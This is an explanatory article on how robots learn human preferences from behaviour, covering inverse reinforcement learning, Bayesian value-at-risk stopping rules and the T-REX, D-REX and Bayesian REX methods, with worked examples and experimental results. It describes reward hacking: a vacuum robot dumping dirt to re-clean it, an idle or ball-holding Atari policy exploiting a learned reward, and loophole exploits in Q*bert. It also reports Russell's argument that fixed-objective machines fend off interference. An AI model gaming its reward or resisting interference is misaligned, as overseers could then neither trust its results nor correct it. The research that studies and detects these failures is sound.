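# How robots learn human preferences from behaviour: the Stanford, UT Austin and Berkeley experiments

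## What is a robot doing when it learns a preference, and which labs worked on it?

In preference learning, a robot works out what a person wants from what the person does. The person might guide the robot's arm through a task, pick the better of two motions on a screen, or push the arm away from something fragile. The robot uses this behaviour to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each way of doing the task a number, higher when the person wants it more. It then plans motions that score well under that estimate. More often, engineers write the reward function by hand.

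From about 2016, three university groups in the United States built robots that learn human preferences from behaviour. Dorsa Sadigh led the group at Stanford, Scott Niekum led the group at the University of Texas at Austin, and Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell worked at Berkeley.

### Why not write the goal down?

A self-driving car programmed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Yet people in the street, asked what they want from a self-driving car, will answer "collision avoidance", Sadigh told Quanta Magazine in 2020. She had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Its programmers had made it avoid contact with moving objects, without accounting for how little a bag matters or for the drivers waiting behind.

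The bag alone is weak evidence, because it could be seen as a perception problem that a camera system able to recognise bags would fix. But even a car that saw everything perfectly would face trade-offs, such as how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid one hard stop. Most passengers have never considered that question, and few could answer it in units that a planning program can use. A reward function needs an answer because it has to add comfort, speed and safety into a single number.

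A badly chosen reward can also do harm that an incomplete one does not. If a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, it earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

Russell turned such cases into a general argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply an objective, and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. He thinks this works on a simulated chessboard but fails in the real world, where people are very unlikely to state the objective completely and correctly. He also thinks more capable machines make the problem worse, because a machine that is good at pursuing a fixed objective will also be good at gathering resources for it and fending off interference.

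Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote his doctorate at Berkeley under Dragan, Russell and Pieter Abbeel, traced the problem to the Markov decision process, the field's central model of decisions over time. The model describes how each action changes the state of the world and what reward follows, and it assumes the reward is given from outside. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he said this assumption was fine for making progress but had blinded researchers to the importance of getting the objective right.

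Russell's alternative, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, consists of three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The unusual ingredient is uncertainty about the objective. Russell points out that AI researchers gave up in the 1980s on the idea that a machine could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet they mostly went on treating the objective as certain. He grants that a machine unsure between several objectives can average them and pursue the average, leaving the standard model unchanged, if no further evidence about the objective can ever arrive. But when a person nearby is behaving in ways that carry such evidence, a machine that only averages ignores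 that information. The example further on calculates how much is lost in a small case.

These principles are a proposal for how to design machines, and no experiment tests them as a whole. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell and his team had greatly clarified the problem and helped specify the behaviour that researchers should aim for, but he did not say they had solved it.

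### The groups and their leaders

The groups approached the same question differently. Berkeley supplied much of the theory, including assistance games, in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward function but only the person knows what it is. Dragan's InterACT Lab, also at Berkeley, developed algorithms for robots, cars and other systems that work with and around people. Sadigh came to the subject through autonomous cars that share the road with human drivers, and her group, ILIAD, later worked on robot arms. Niekum's lab in Austin, the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL), focused most on guarantees. One of the questions listed on its web page, *Research Questions*, is how to guarantee that a robot that keeps learning will dispose of a hazardous material correctly.

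Niekum moved from Texas to UMass Amherst in September 2022, according to the university's page *Scott Niekum*. His current page there lists him as a professor, director of SCALAR, a laboratory for safe and aligned robot learning, and an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics. In a biography on the conference site Underline, Dragan describes herself as on leave from Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, and a 2026 copy of FAR.AI's *Anca Dragan* still lists both posts. Her recent writing has moved somewhat away from robot arms and includes an essay with Rohin Shah, published by the DeepMind Institute, on why developers should keep the written reasoning of AI systems readable. Sadigh remains an associate professor at Stanford, on partial leave until the end of May 2027 according to Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh*.

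Their students and postdocs spread the methods further. Yuchen Cui earned her doctorate in Niekum's laboratory, was a postdoc in Sadigh's and then became an assistant professor at UCLA. Stanford ILIAD's *People* also records that Erdem Bıyık moved to the University of Southern California, Dylan Losey to Virginia Tech and Minae Kwon to the AI company Anthropic. The university named on a paper is therefore at best a rough guide to the tradition the paper comes from.

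### From behaviour to reward

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot or a person goes through during a task, such as every position of an arm between picking up a mug and setting it down. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its length, its top speed or its distance from a laptop. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

The reward function ties these together. In its commonest form it is a weighted sum of features:

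reward of a trajectory = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A large negative weight on "passes over the laptop" means that the person strongly dislikes it. With the features fixed, learning what somebody wants means estimating a short list of weights. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used this approach for a machine that learns a task by watching an expert. Their example was driving, where nobody can easily write down how to trade one aim against another. The designer no longer has to set the weights but still has to choose every feature that might matter. A robot with no feature for laptops cannot learn that a person worries about them, however long it watches.

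In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Russell posed this problem in 1998 in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. According to the summary on LessWrong, one of his reasons was that people and animals have no visible reward function, so anyone who wants to know it has to reconstruct it. Another was that a machine that learns from a human expert may do better if it first works out what the expert is trying to achieve.

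Learning a reward function, rather than copying a motion, helps a robot adapt when objects move. Suppose a person carries a mug in a curve to the left, around a laptop, and the next day the laptop is on the left. A robot that has copied the curve carries the mug over the keyboard, while one that has learned a penalty for passing over laptops takes a different path. Hadfield-Menell described inverse reinforcement learning this way, as a modelling assumption that an agent is pursuing a goal, which allows a certain kind of generalisation to new settings. It is still an assumption, and some of what people do serves no goal that a robot could usefully adopt.

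Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first full mathematical treatment. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. There are always many such functions, a difficulty that still persists. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They addressed it with a heuristic that prefers the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, and showed that a computer can find this function efficiently by linear programming. They tested the method only on simple problems.

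Besides degeneracy there is the matter of optimality. Real people reach clumsily, forget things and change their minds halfway. If a robot takes every action as the best one available, a single slip can rule out the true reward function for good. Much of the later work therefore uses the noisily rational model, under which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

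The symbol exp stands for the exponential function, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the chance of picking anything but the best option falls towards zero. Between those extremes, the person often chooses a slightly worse option but seldom a much worse one.

The groups mostly use Bayes' theorem to learn from each observation. The robot starts with a prior, its probabilities over possible reward functions before it has seen anything. After each observed choice, it multiplies each reward function's probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior. Because the robot keeps a distribution instead of a single best guess, it can also measure how unsure it still is.

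### One mug, one laptop

A small calculation shows the machinery at work. A robot arm has to carry a mug across a desk on which a laptop stands. The path over the laptop has length 1, and the path around it has length 2. Everybody dislikes length at a rate of one unit of reward per unit of distance. The robot considers two hypotheses about its user. Under hypothesis A the user does not mind a mug above the laptop. Under hypothesis B passing over the laptop costs 3 units. With β = 1 the noisily rational model gives:

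| Hypothesis | Reward, over | Reward, around | Probability that the user goes around |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no penalty | −1 | −2 | 0.27 |
| B: penalty of 3 | −4 | −2 | 0.88 |

The robot starts with even odds between A and B and watches the user carry the mug around. That choice is about 3.3 times as likely under B as under A, so the probability of B rises from 0.50 to 0.77. If the user goes around a second time, the odds multiply again, to about 10.7 to 1, and the probability of B rises to 0.91.

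If the user had gone over the laptop the first time, B would have dropped to 0.14, a bigger shift than the one to 0.77. This is because a user who minds the laptop loses 2 units by going over it, and so rarely does, while a user who does not mind loses only 1 unit by taking the long way, which a noisily rational person will do fairly often. Going over is therefore stronger evidence than taking the long way, even though the two choices look equally informative.

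How much the robot learns from a choice depends on β. At β = 0, the user goes around the laptop half the time under either hypothesis, so the probability of B stays at 0.50 however long the robot watches. At β = 5, a single trip around the laptop raises it to 0.99. That is efficient if the user really is so consistent, but if the user went around because the phone rang, the robot becomes almost certain because of an accident. Overrating people's rationality in this way can lead to bad behaviour later. The formula also contains β and the weights only as a product, so a steady person with mild preferences and an erratic person with strong ones can produce exactly the same choices. The robot cannot tell them apart unless it fixes either β or the weights beforehand.

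Degeneracy also remains, in a milder form. Suppose the robot is trying to learn whether the penalty is 3 or 10. A user with a penalty of 3 goes around the laptop 0.88 of the time, and a user with a penalty of 10 does so more than 0.99 of the time, so ten trips around raise the robot's probability for the larger penalty only from 0.50 to 0.78. If the detour is lengthened to 6, a user with a penalty of 3 mostly goes over the laptop, while a user with a penalty of 10 still goes around. A single trip around then raises the probability to 0.89. Good evidence about a preference comes from situations in which the candidate preferences lead to different behaviour, so a robot that can arrange such situations, or ask about them, has an advantage over one that only watches.

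The same desk example can be used to quantify Russell's answer to the averaging objection. Before observing the user, a robot that averages A and B expects a penalty of 1.5 for passing over the laptop. It therefore goes around, for a reward of −2, even for users who would have preferred the shorter path. If it could learn the truth first, it would go over for A and around for B, for an average reward of −1.5, so the information is worth 0.5. Observing one noisy choice by the user and acting on the posterior recovers about half of that gain, while a robot that settles on the average and stops observing gets none of it.

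The robot compares two numerical hypotheses written by its designers, using a formula they assumed for how humans choose. It can do this without understanding mugs, laptops or spilled coffee. If the user is actually worried about a stack of papers beside the laptop, neither hypothesis is true, but the robot will still assign a high posterior probability to whichever one better predicts the user's path.

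### Where the experiments take place

Quanta Magazine mentioned self-driving cars that started backing up a little at four-way stops to signal to human drivers that they should go ahead. The sentence did not make clear whether the cars were real or simulated, or whether the drivers were real people. These distinctions matter a lot in preference learning, and the experiments fall into three kinds.

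Some experiments run entirely on a computer, in a video game or a simulated world, so researchers can repeat them thousands of times at little expense. Often the "person" is also a program, which makes its choices by the noisily rational formula with weights that the researchers picked. Such a test can show that an algorithm recovers the right weights when its assumptions hold, and how much data it needs. Because the researchers built those assumptions into both the algorithm and the simulated person, the test can't show whether the assumptions hold for real people.

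Other experiments put a human participant in front of a simulator. Innovators Under 35's *Dorsa Sadigh* describes a widely cited 2016 study in which Sadigh and her colleagues had real people drive a car in a simulation resembling a video game, among autonomous cars that followed preplanned routes. Real people respond with delays and inconsistencies, so the algorithm can fail for reasons that its designers did not build in. But because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, people may well take risks that they would not take on a road, and a robot that learns from them will then learn how they prefer to drive in a game.

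The most demanding tests use a physical robot with a person in the room. The robot has to work with imperfect sensors and joints, and a participant standing next to a moving arm has reasons to care what it does. In Niekum's Austin laboratory, a two-armed robot named Gemini watched a person set a table. When the person placed a fork to the left of a plate, Gemini could not determine at first whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but it could after a few demonstrations. This ambiguity is an example of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. Studies with physical robots are also slow and expensive, so they tend to have few participants and short tasks.

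## How does a robot know when it has seen enough demonstrations?

After one demonstration, Gemini could not tell the rule "left of the plate" from the rule "this spot on the table". Both rules predict the same position for the fork, so by Bayes' theorem the odds between them do not change. Nine more demonstrations with the plate in the same place would not help either, so somebody has to move the plate. If the demonstrator then puts the fork to the left of the plate, the fixed-spot rule becomes improbable, and if the fork goes back to its old spot, the "left of the plate" rule becomes improbable.

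How badly a robot could still go wrong is a better measure of how much it has learned than the number of demonstrations it has seen. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an estimate of that risk to choose the robot's next question and to decide when it should stop asking.

### Finding the riskiest layout

The robot needs a reward for every point on the table where it might put an item. Brown and his co-authors built this reward from bumps, one centred on each object already on the table:

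R(x) = w₁ × exp(−d₁² ÷ σ₁²) + w₂ × exp(−d₂² ÷ σ₂²) + …

Here d₁ is the distance from the point x to the centre of the first bump, and σ₁ sets the width of that bump. The weight w₁ is positive if the person wants the item near that object and negative if they want it away from it. Nine more bumps sit at fixed points spread evenly over the table, in case the person cares about a place on the table rather than the objects.

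After one demonstration, many sets of weights remain plausible. The robot draws a sample of them from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that wanders through the possible weights and spends the most time where the posterior is highest. The most probable set serves as its best guess. It then goes through a loop:

1. It generates random new layouts, each by changing the position of one object.
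2. In each layout it finds the best spot for the item under its best guess, and the best spot under every sampled set of weights.
3. It measures the distance between the two spots. This is the placement error it would make if that sample were the truth.
4. It sorts the errors for each layout and reads off their value at risk.
5. It asks for a demonstration in the layout with the highest value at risk, then updates the posterior.
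6. It stops once the highest value at risk falls below a threshold that the user has set.

The 0.95 value at risk, a measure from finance, is the smallest number z for which the loss is at most z with probability 0.95 or more. If the robot sorts 1,000 sampled errors from smallest to largest, the 0.95 value at risk is roughly the 950th error.

In the fork example, the two rules are equally likely and the robot's best guess is "left of the plate". With the plate in its usual place, both rules pick the same spot, so the risked error is 0 cm. Moving a glass leaves it at 0 cm. If the plate moves 10 cm, the two spots are 10 cm apart, and if it moves 30 cm, they are 30 cm apart. The robot asks about the layout where the plate has moved 30 cm.

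Suppose the person puts the fork beside the plate, and this is ten times as likely under the plate rule as under the fixed-spot rule. The probability of the fixed-spot rule drops from 0.50 to 0.09. That is still above 0.05, so the value at risk remains 30 cm and the robot asks again. A second answer like this lowers the probability to 0.01, the value at risk falls to 0 cm, and the robot stops.

At that point there is still a 1% chance of a 30 cm error, which the measure doesn't count. It wouldn't count a 3-metre error with the same probability either. This hardly matters for forks, but it would for the hazardous material in Niekum's research questions. A cautious user can raise the level from 0.95 to 0.99 or higher, or switch to conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases.

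### Spoons, vases and a highway

In the table-setting experiments, a vase belonged in the centre of a table with four other objects, but not on top of any of them. A spoon belonged in a bowl on a table with six distractor objects. For each question, the robot picked the riskiest of 50 random layouts, and Brown and colleagues compared it with a robot that asked about layouts at random. They ran 100 trials and measured the placement error on 200 random test layouts. The risk-based questions led to smaller errors in both tasks. The 0.95 value at risk also stayed above the robot's actual worst error and came closer to it with more demonstrations.

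In these trials, a program rather than a person gave the demonstrations. It placed the items according to a reward that the researchers had written, which spared them from rearranging the table for every question. They then put the learned weights on the real robot and checked where it placed things in a variety of layouts. This test shows that the weights work on a real arm, but not that the robot can learn them from people, whose preferences may not be sums of bumps.

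In Quanta Magazine's account of Gemini, by contrast, a person placed a fork. The difference matters because a bump is the same in every direction. It can represent "in the bowl" or "away from the glass" but not "to the left of the plate", so a robot that learned the fork rule would have needed some other feature as well.

In the driving experiment, the researchers supplied the demonstrations themselves, using a keyboard. They steered a car along a simulated three-lane highway at twice the speed of the two other cars, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. As they gave the program more initial demonstrations, its questions shifted to rarer situations that the demonstrations had not covered. The experiment had no true reward to compare against, so it only illustrates which questions the method picks.

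In simulations on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, questions based on value at risk reduced the robot's loss faster than random questions, and faster than an older method that asks where the robot is least sure which action the person would take. The robot learned more per question with a method that seeks the most information about the reward, but that method took about 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with a hundredth of a second for value at risk. The advantage of value at risk over random questions was modest where most states were informative, but in a grid with few informative states, random questioning needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

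### A guarantee from one demonstration

The risk estimate came from earlier work in the same laboratory. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) imagined a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want a limit on how much worse the robot might do than the best possible policy. The hospital can't calculate that difference directly because the true reward is unknown. Brown and Niekum instead calculated the difference for every reward sampled from the posterior and took a high quantile. To allow for the error from using a finite sample, their formula takes the 961st-smallest of 1,000 differences instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that the estimate is not too low.

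In 200 random grid worlds, Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration to get a bound that Syed and Schapire's earlier formula would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match. Brown and Niekum's bound held in 98% of the trials. The older guarantee is stronger, however, because it has to hold even for reward functions that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum's method needs fewer demonstrations mostly because it gives such reward functions little weight.

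A value-at-risk bound can help someone choose between policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving, produced by a program, to rank three policies. The first kept to the right-hand lane and never crashed, the second stayed on the road but ignored the other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Their value-at-risk bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, where lower is better, so the ranking was correct. A worst-case bound based on how often each feature occurred ranked the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so staying in the right-hand lane differed greatly from the demonstration, while collisions were too rare to affect the bound much.

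### Choosing a stopping point

A threshold in centimetres is easy to understand, but most tasks have no such unit. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged but makes every loss ten times as large. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggested dividing the loss by the value of the best policy, so that a user could ask for a loss of at most 5%. This percentage doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it does change when the same amount is added to every policy's value. If the best policy earns 10 and the robot earns 9, the loss is 10%. If every policy earns 90 more whatever the robot does, the same loss becomes 1%.

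Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by comparing the robot with a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (value of best policy − value of robot's policy) ÷ (value of best policy − value of random policy)

A score of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance. The robot stops when the 0.95 value at risk of this score falls below the user's threshold.

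They compared the value-at-risk rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments. One stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for several consecutive demonstrations. It often stopped too early, because the policy also stays the same when the demonstrations are repetitive. For example, ten demonstrations of placing a fork beside a plate that never moves would satisfy it. The other rule holds back some demonstrations and stops when the robot's policy reproduces them. It was about as accurate as the value-at-risk rule, but the value-at-risk rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in the grid and driving environments.

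Trinh and colleagues also recruited 11 people to teach a program through an online interface, in a grid world and a driving game. The value-at-risk rule required demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving game, while the two simpler rules required between 45% and 69%. Participants rated the policies learned under the value-at-risk rule slightly higher on average, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Mistakes made up 14% of the demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving game.

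The rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrators, probably because people chose informative states and the simulated demonstrators chose at random. In simulation, letting the robot choose the states by value at risk reduced the number of demonstrations by only about 13%. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest that a robot's questions may add less when its teacher already chooses carefully what to show.

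### Is the riskiest question the most useful one?

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Austin method leads the robot to ask the wrong question. The robot faces two choices in a row. One action earns 2 points and the other loses 2 at the first choice, and the amounts are 10 at the second. The robot knows the amounts but not which action earns them, and it may start at either choice. It asks about the first choice because the potential loss is greatest from there, since a robot that starts at the first choice can also lose points at the second. If each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the answer lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second choice would lower it to 1.

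With the new method, the robot asks for the demonstration that should reveal the most about whether its current actions are mistakes. The Austin method did about as well on random 8-by-8 grids. On larger grids with only two possible starting points, a version of the new method that concentrates on states the robot is likely to visit reached zero loss by the 50th question, and the Austin method lagged behind.

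Bajgar and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed, the first such proof for active learning from demonstrators who make mistakes. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, β = 4, a discount of 0.9 per step and a 10% chance of losing more than 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. The proof shows that the robot will eventually stop asking for demonstrations, but the limit is far too loose to help plan a teaching session. The proof also covers only problems with a finite number of states and a known β.

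### What the guarantee assumes

A 95% guarantee of this kind means 95% according to the robot's posterior, so it can fail without warning if the model behind the posterior is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from varying β, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. When Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds were accurate for values of β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, the robot treated random actions as deliberate choices, and the bounds were often lower than the true loss.

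The robot must also be able to find the best policy for any reward it samples, and its features must include everything the person cares about (discussed in a later section). In the table-setting task, the risk estimate covers only the layouts the robot generates. If 1 layout in 100 is dangerous, a random batch of 50 will contain no dangerous layouts about 60% of the time.

People's attention is harder to model. Somebody who shows a robot how to carry a cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. A robot using standard methods takes this variation as a sign that the laptop does not matter. It could become confident of this and stop asking, although the person was only busy with the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, so that the robot can represent a person who cares about the laptop but was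 not attending to it. When a feature varies more than expected, the robot names it and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

Merker and colleagues tested such requests with 12 people and a real Franka arm. All the participants knew that the cup had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. When it asked for just as many extra demonstrations without explanation, the learned reward got worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first did not help. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so they did not test whether it could find that feature from people's demonstrations.

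## Can a robot do better than the people who demonstrated the task?

A robot can sometimes do better than its demonstrators if it learns which demonstrations were better than others. Many people can tell a good performance from a bad one without being able to give a good one themselves. Someone who guides a heavy robot arm through a household chore will probably do it clumsily, and a robot that treats the clumsiness as intended will reproduce it.

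The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. A cloned policy usually does about as well as the average demonstration. It can do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are random, because they then partly cancel out.

Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning share this limit. They look for a goal behind the motions, but they do it by searching for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. If somebody always carries the mug along a long, wobbly path, the reward function that fits best will favour long, wobbly paths. The noisily rational model allows for occasional slips, but it can't distinguish a person who is consistently bad at a task from one who wants something else.

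Ranking the demonstrations supplies the missing information. Suppose the person carries the mug around the laptop on paths of length 5, 4 and 3, and ranks the shortest path best and the longest worst. A reward function that explains this ranking must penalise length or something that goes with it. If it penalises length, the robot will choose the path of length 2, which the person never demonstrated. The ranking also rules out Ng and Russell's degenerate reward of zero for everything, because that would give all three paths the same score.

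### T-REX: learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built this idea into a method called T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. A neural network gives each state a reward, and the sum of these rewards over a trajectory is the trajectory's score, R. If trajectory 2 ranks above trajectory 1, the model's probability for that ranking is:

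P = exp(R₂) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the noisily rational formula with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln P, over many pairs.

If the network scores the worse trajectory 2 and the better one 3, then P = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The correction to each score is proportional to 1 − P, so it is almost three times as large in the second case. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 103 would give the same loss as 2 and 3.

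Twelve ranked demonstrations yield just 66 pairs, very few for training a neural network. Brown and his co-authors therefore cut the trajectories into short clips and labelled each clip by the rank of the trajectory it came from. For most of the Atari video games they tested, this gave 6,000 pairs of clips. Some of the labels are wrong, since a bad game can contain good moments, but the training data is far more varied. Once the network has learned a reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning program practises the game to maximise it. Nobody has to supervise the practice, and the method doesn't need a record of which buttons the demonstrator pressed.

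### How often did it beat the best demonstration?

The demonstrations for the main Atari test came from a program at various early stages of its training. The researchers ranked them by the true game score, but hid the score and the number of lives from the network. They then repeated the test with rankings from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched pairs of videos and picked the better performance. Six people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.

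| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

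T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it learned from the true ranking, and in five when it learned from people's rankings. These figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score. A user without that score could not pick the best run this way.

A program can outscore the demonstrations even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the program found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long games without a clear winner. The Space Invaders result is better evidence of extrapolation because the screen with the highest predicted reward showed all the aliens destroyed, a point no demonstration had reached.

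Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, again ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice score in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, these games require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

The locomotion tests used three simulated robots, the half-cheetah, the hopper and the ant, which had to move forward as fast as possible. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight sets. With the worst set, the half-cheetah travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration, although a program trained on the true reward reached 199. The exception was the ant's better set, where T-REX reached 7.3 units and the best demonstration reached 54.6. The reward T-REX learned from that set matched the true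 reward less closely.

The ranking does not have to be perfect. In the hopper task, performance held up reasonably well when up to about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Ranking the demonstrations by when the learning program produced them, with later ones counted as better, also gave comparable results on most sets, so a robot could in principle learn from watching a beginner practise.

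### D-REX: making a ranking out of noise

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for people to rank demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator's policy and then adds random actions to make the clone perform worse. At a noise level of 0.25, the clone takes a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noise, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance, and passes them to T-REX. In the Atari tests, D-REX turned 10 unranked demonstrations into 100 ranked ones at five noise levels.

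The same paper gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > feature gap + 2 × largest reward error ÷ (1 − γ)

The return is the total reward, with each step weighted γ times as much as the one before. The feature gap is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature totals and the best policy's. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 in any state and γ is 0.99, the last term is 2. The guarantee then covers only demonstrators who fall short of the best possible return by more than 2 points, or by even more if there is a feature gap. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, and the low scores of the Atari demonstrations left plenty of room for improvement. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because it depends on the true reward, which is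 unknown.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in all but one of nine tasks, which comprised two simulated locomotion tasks and seven Atari games. The half-cheetah learned to earn 973 points from a single demonstration that earned 188. The exception was Pong, again a problem, where D-REX scored −9.5 against 14 for the best demonstration. In Q*bert, the program exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, the average improvement in the Atari games was 39%.

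In many games, players who survive longer score higher, so a network could do well by rewarding survival alone. Brown and colleagues checked this by training another program that earned one point for every time step. D-REX did better than that program in every game except Pong.

The assumption about noise is harder to defend outside these tasks. If a cloned policy has jammed a robot arm against a shelf, a few random movements might free it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises this objection for more complex tasks and proposes a method that instead infers the skill of the demonstrators in a mixed set.

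### Bayesian REX: how badly might the policy do?

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function, with no measure of how wrong it might be. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) wanted a posterior over reward functions so that they could calculate bounds like those in the previous section. The usual Bayesian method was too slow because it has to work out the best policy for each reward function it considers, which took more than ten hours of training each time for an Atari game.

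Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids this by first training a network to compress each game screen into 64 numbers. To make these numbers useful, the network learns to fit the ranking, reconstruct the original image, and predict the next screen, the action between two screens and the time separating them. The method then freezes the network and treats the 64 numbers as features, so that a reward function is a list of 64 weights. It adds up the features of each demonstration once and stores the totals, so testing a new set of weights against the ranking takes only a few hundred multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

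Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. To bound a policy's performance, the method scores it under every sampled reward and takes the 5th percentile of those scores, a form of value at risk.

Brown and colleagues used this bound to look for reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They suspected that their Beam Rider reward functions gave a small reward for every time step, so they tested a policy that did nothing and survived until the emulator timed out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best ordinary policy they tested, but its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary policy. Someone comparing only the averages would have chosen the idle policy, which had a true score of zero, but the bound revealed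 the problem.

In Breakout the bound was less helpful. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, slightly above that of the weakest ordinary policy. The policy with the highest true score, 401, had a 5th percentile of −370. This is probably because no demonstration had scored more than 32 or hit the top layers of bricks, so the posterior could not rule out that hitting them was bad. This is awkward for a method meant to surpass its demonstrators, because a policy that does something new and good can look as risky as one that cheats. The researchers point out that the bounds also rely on good features, accurate preferences and enough sampling.

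### Physical robots

All the results above come from video games and simulators, and there is much less evidence from real robots. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), a successor to D-REX, a Sawyer arm learned a topspin table-tennis stroke from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations, which the researchers gave by moving the arm. The learned strokes averaged 86 points under the method's own reward, compared with 62 for the demonstrations. But the 86-point average covers only ten successful strokes, and a policy trained to maximise a reward should score well on it.

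Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, used T-REX to train a surgical robot that removes tissue attachments with an electrically heated tool. In two simulated tasks, a program supplied the demonstrations and a reward written by the researchers ranked them. The robot did 64% and 45% better than pure imitation on these tasks. On real cattle muscle, it succeeded in five of seven trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 30% to 96%. The count alone also doesn't show that the robot outdid a human demonstrator.

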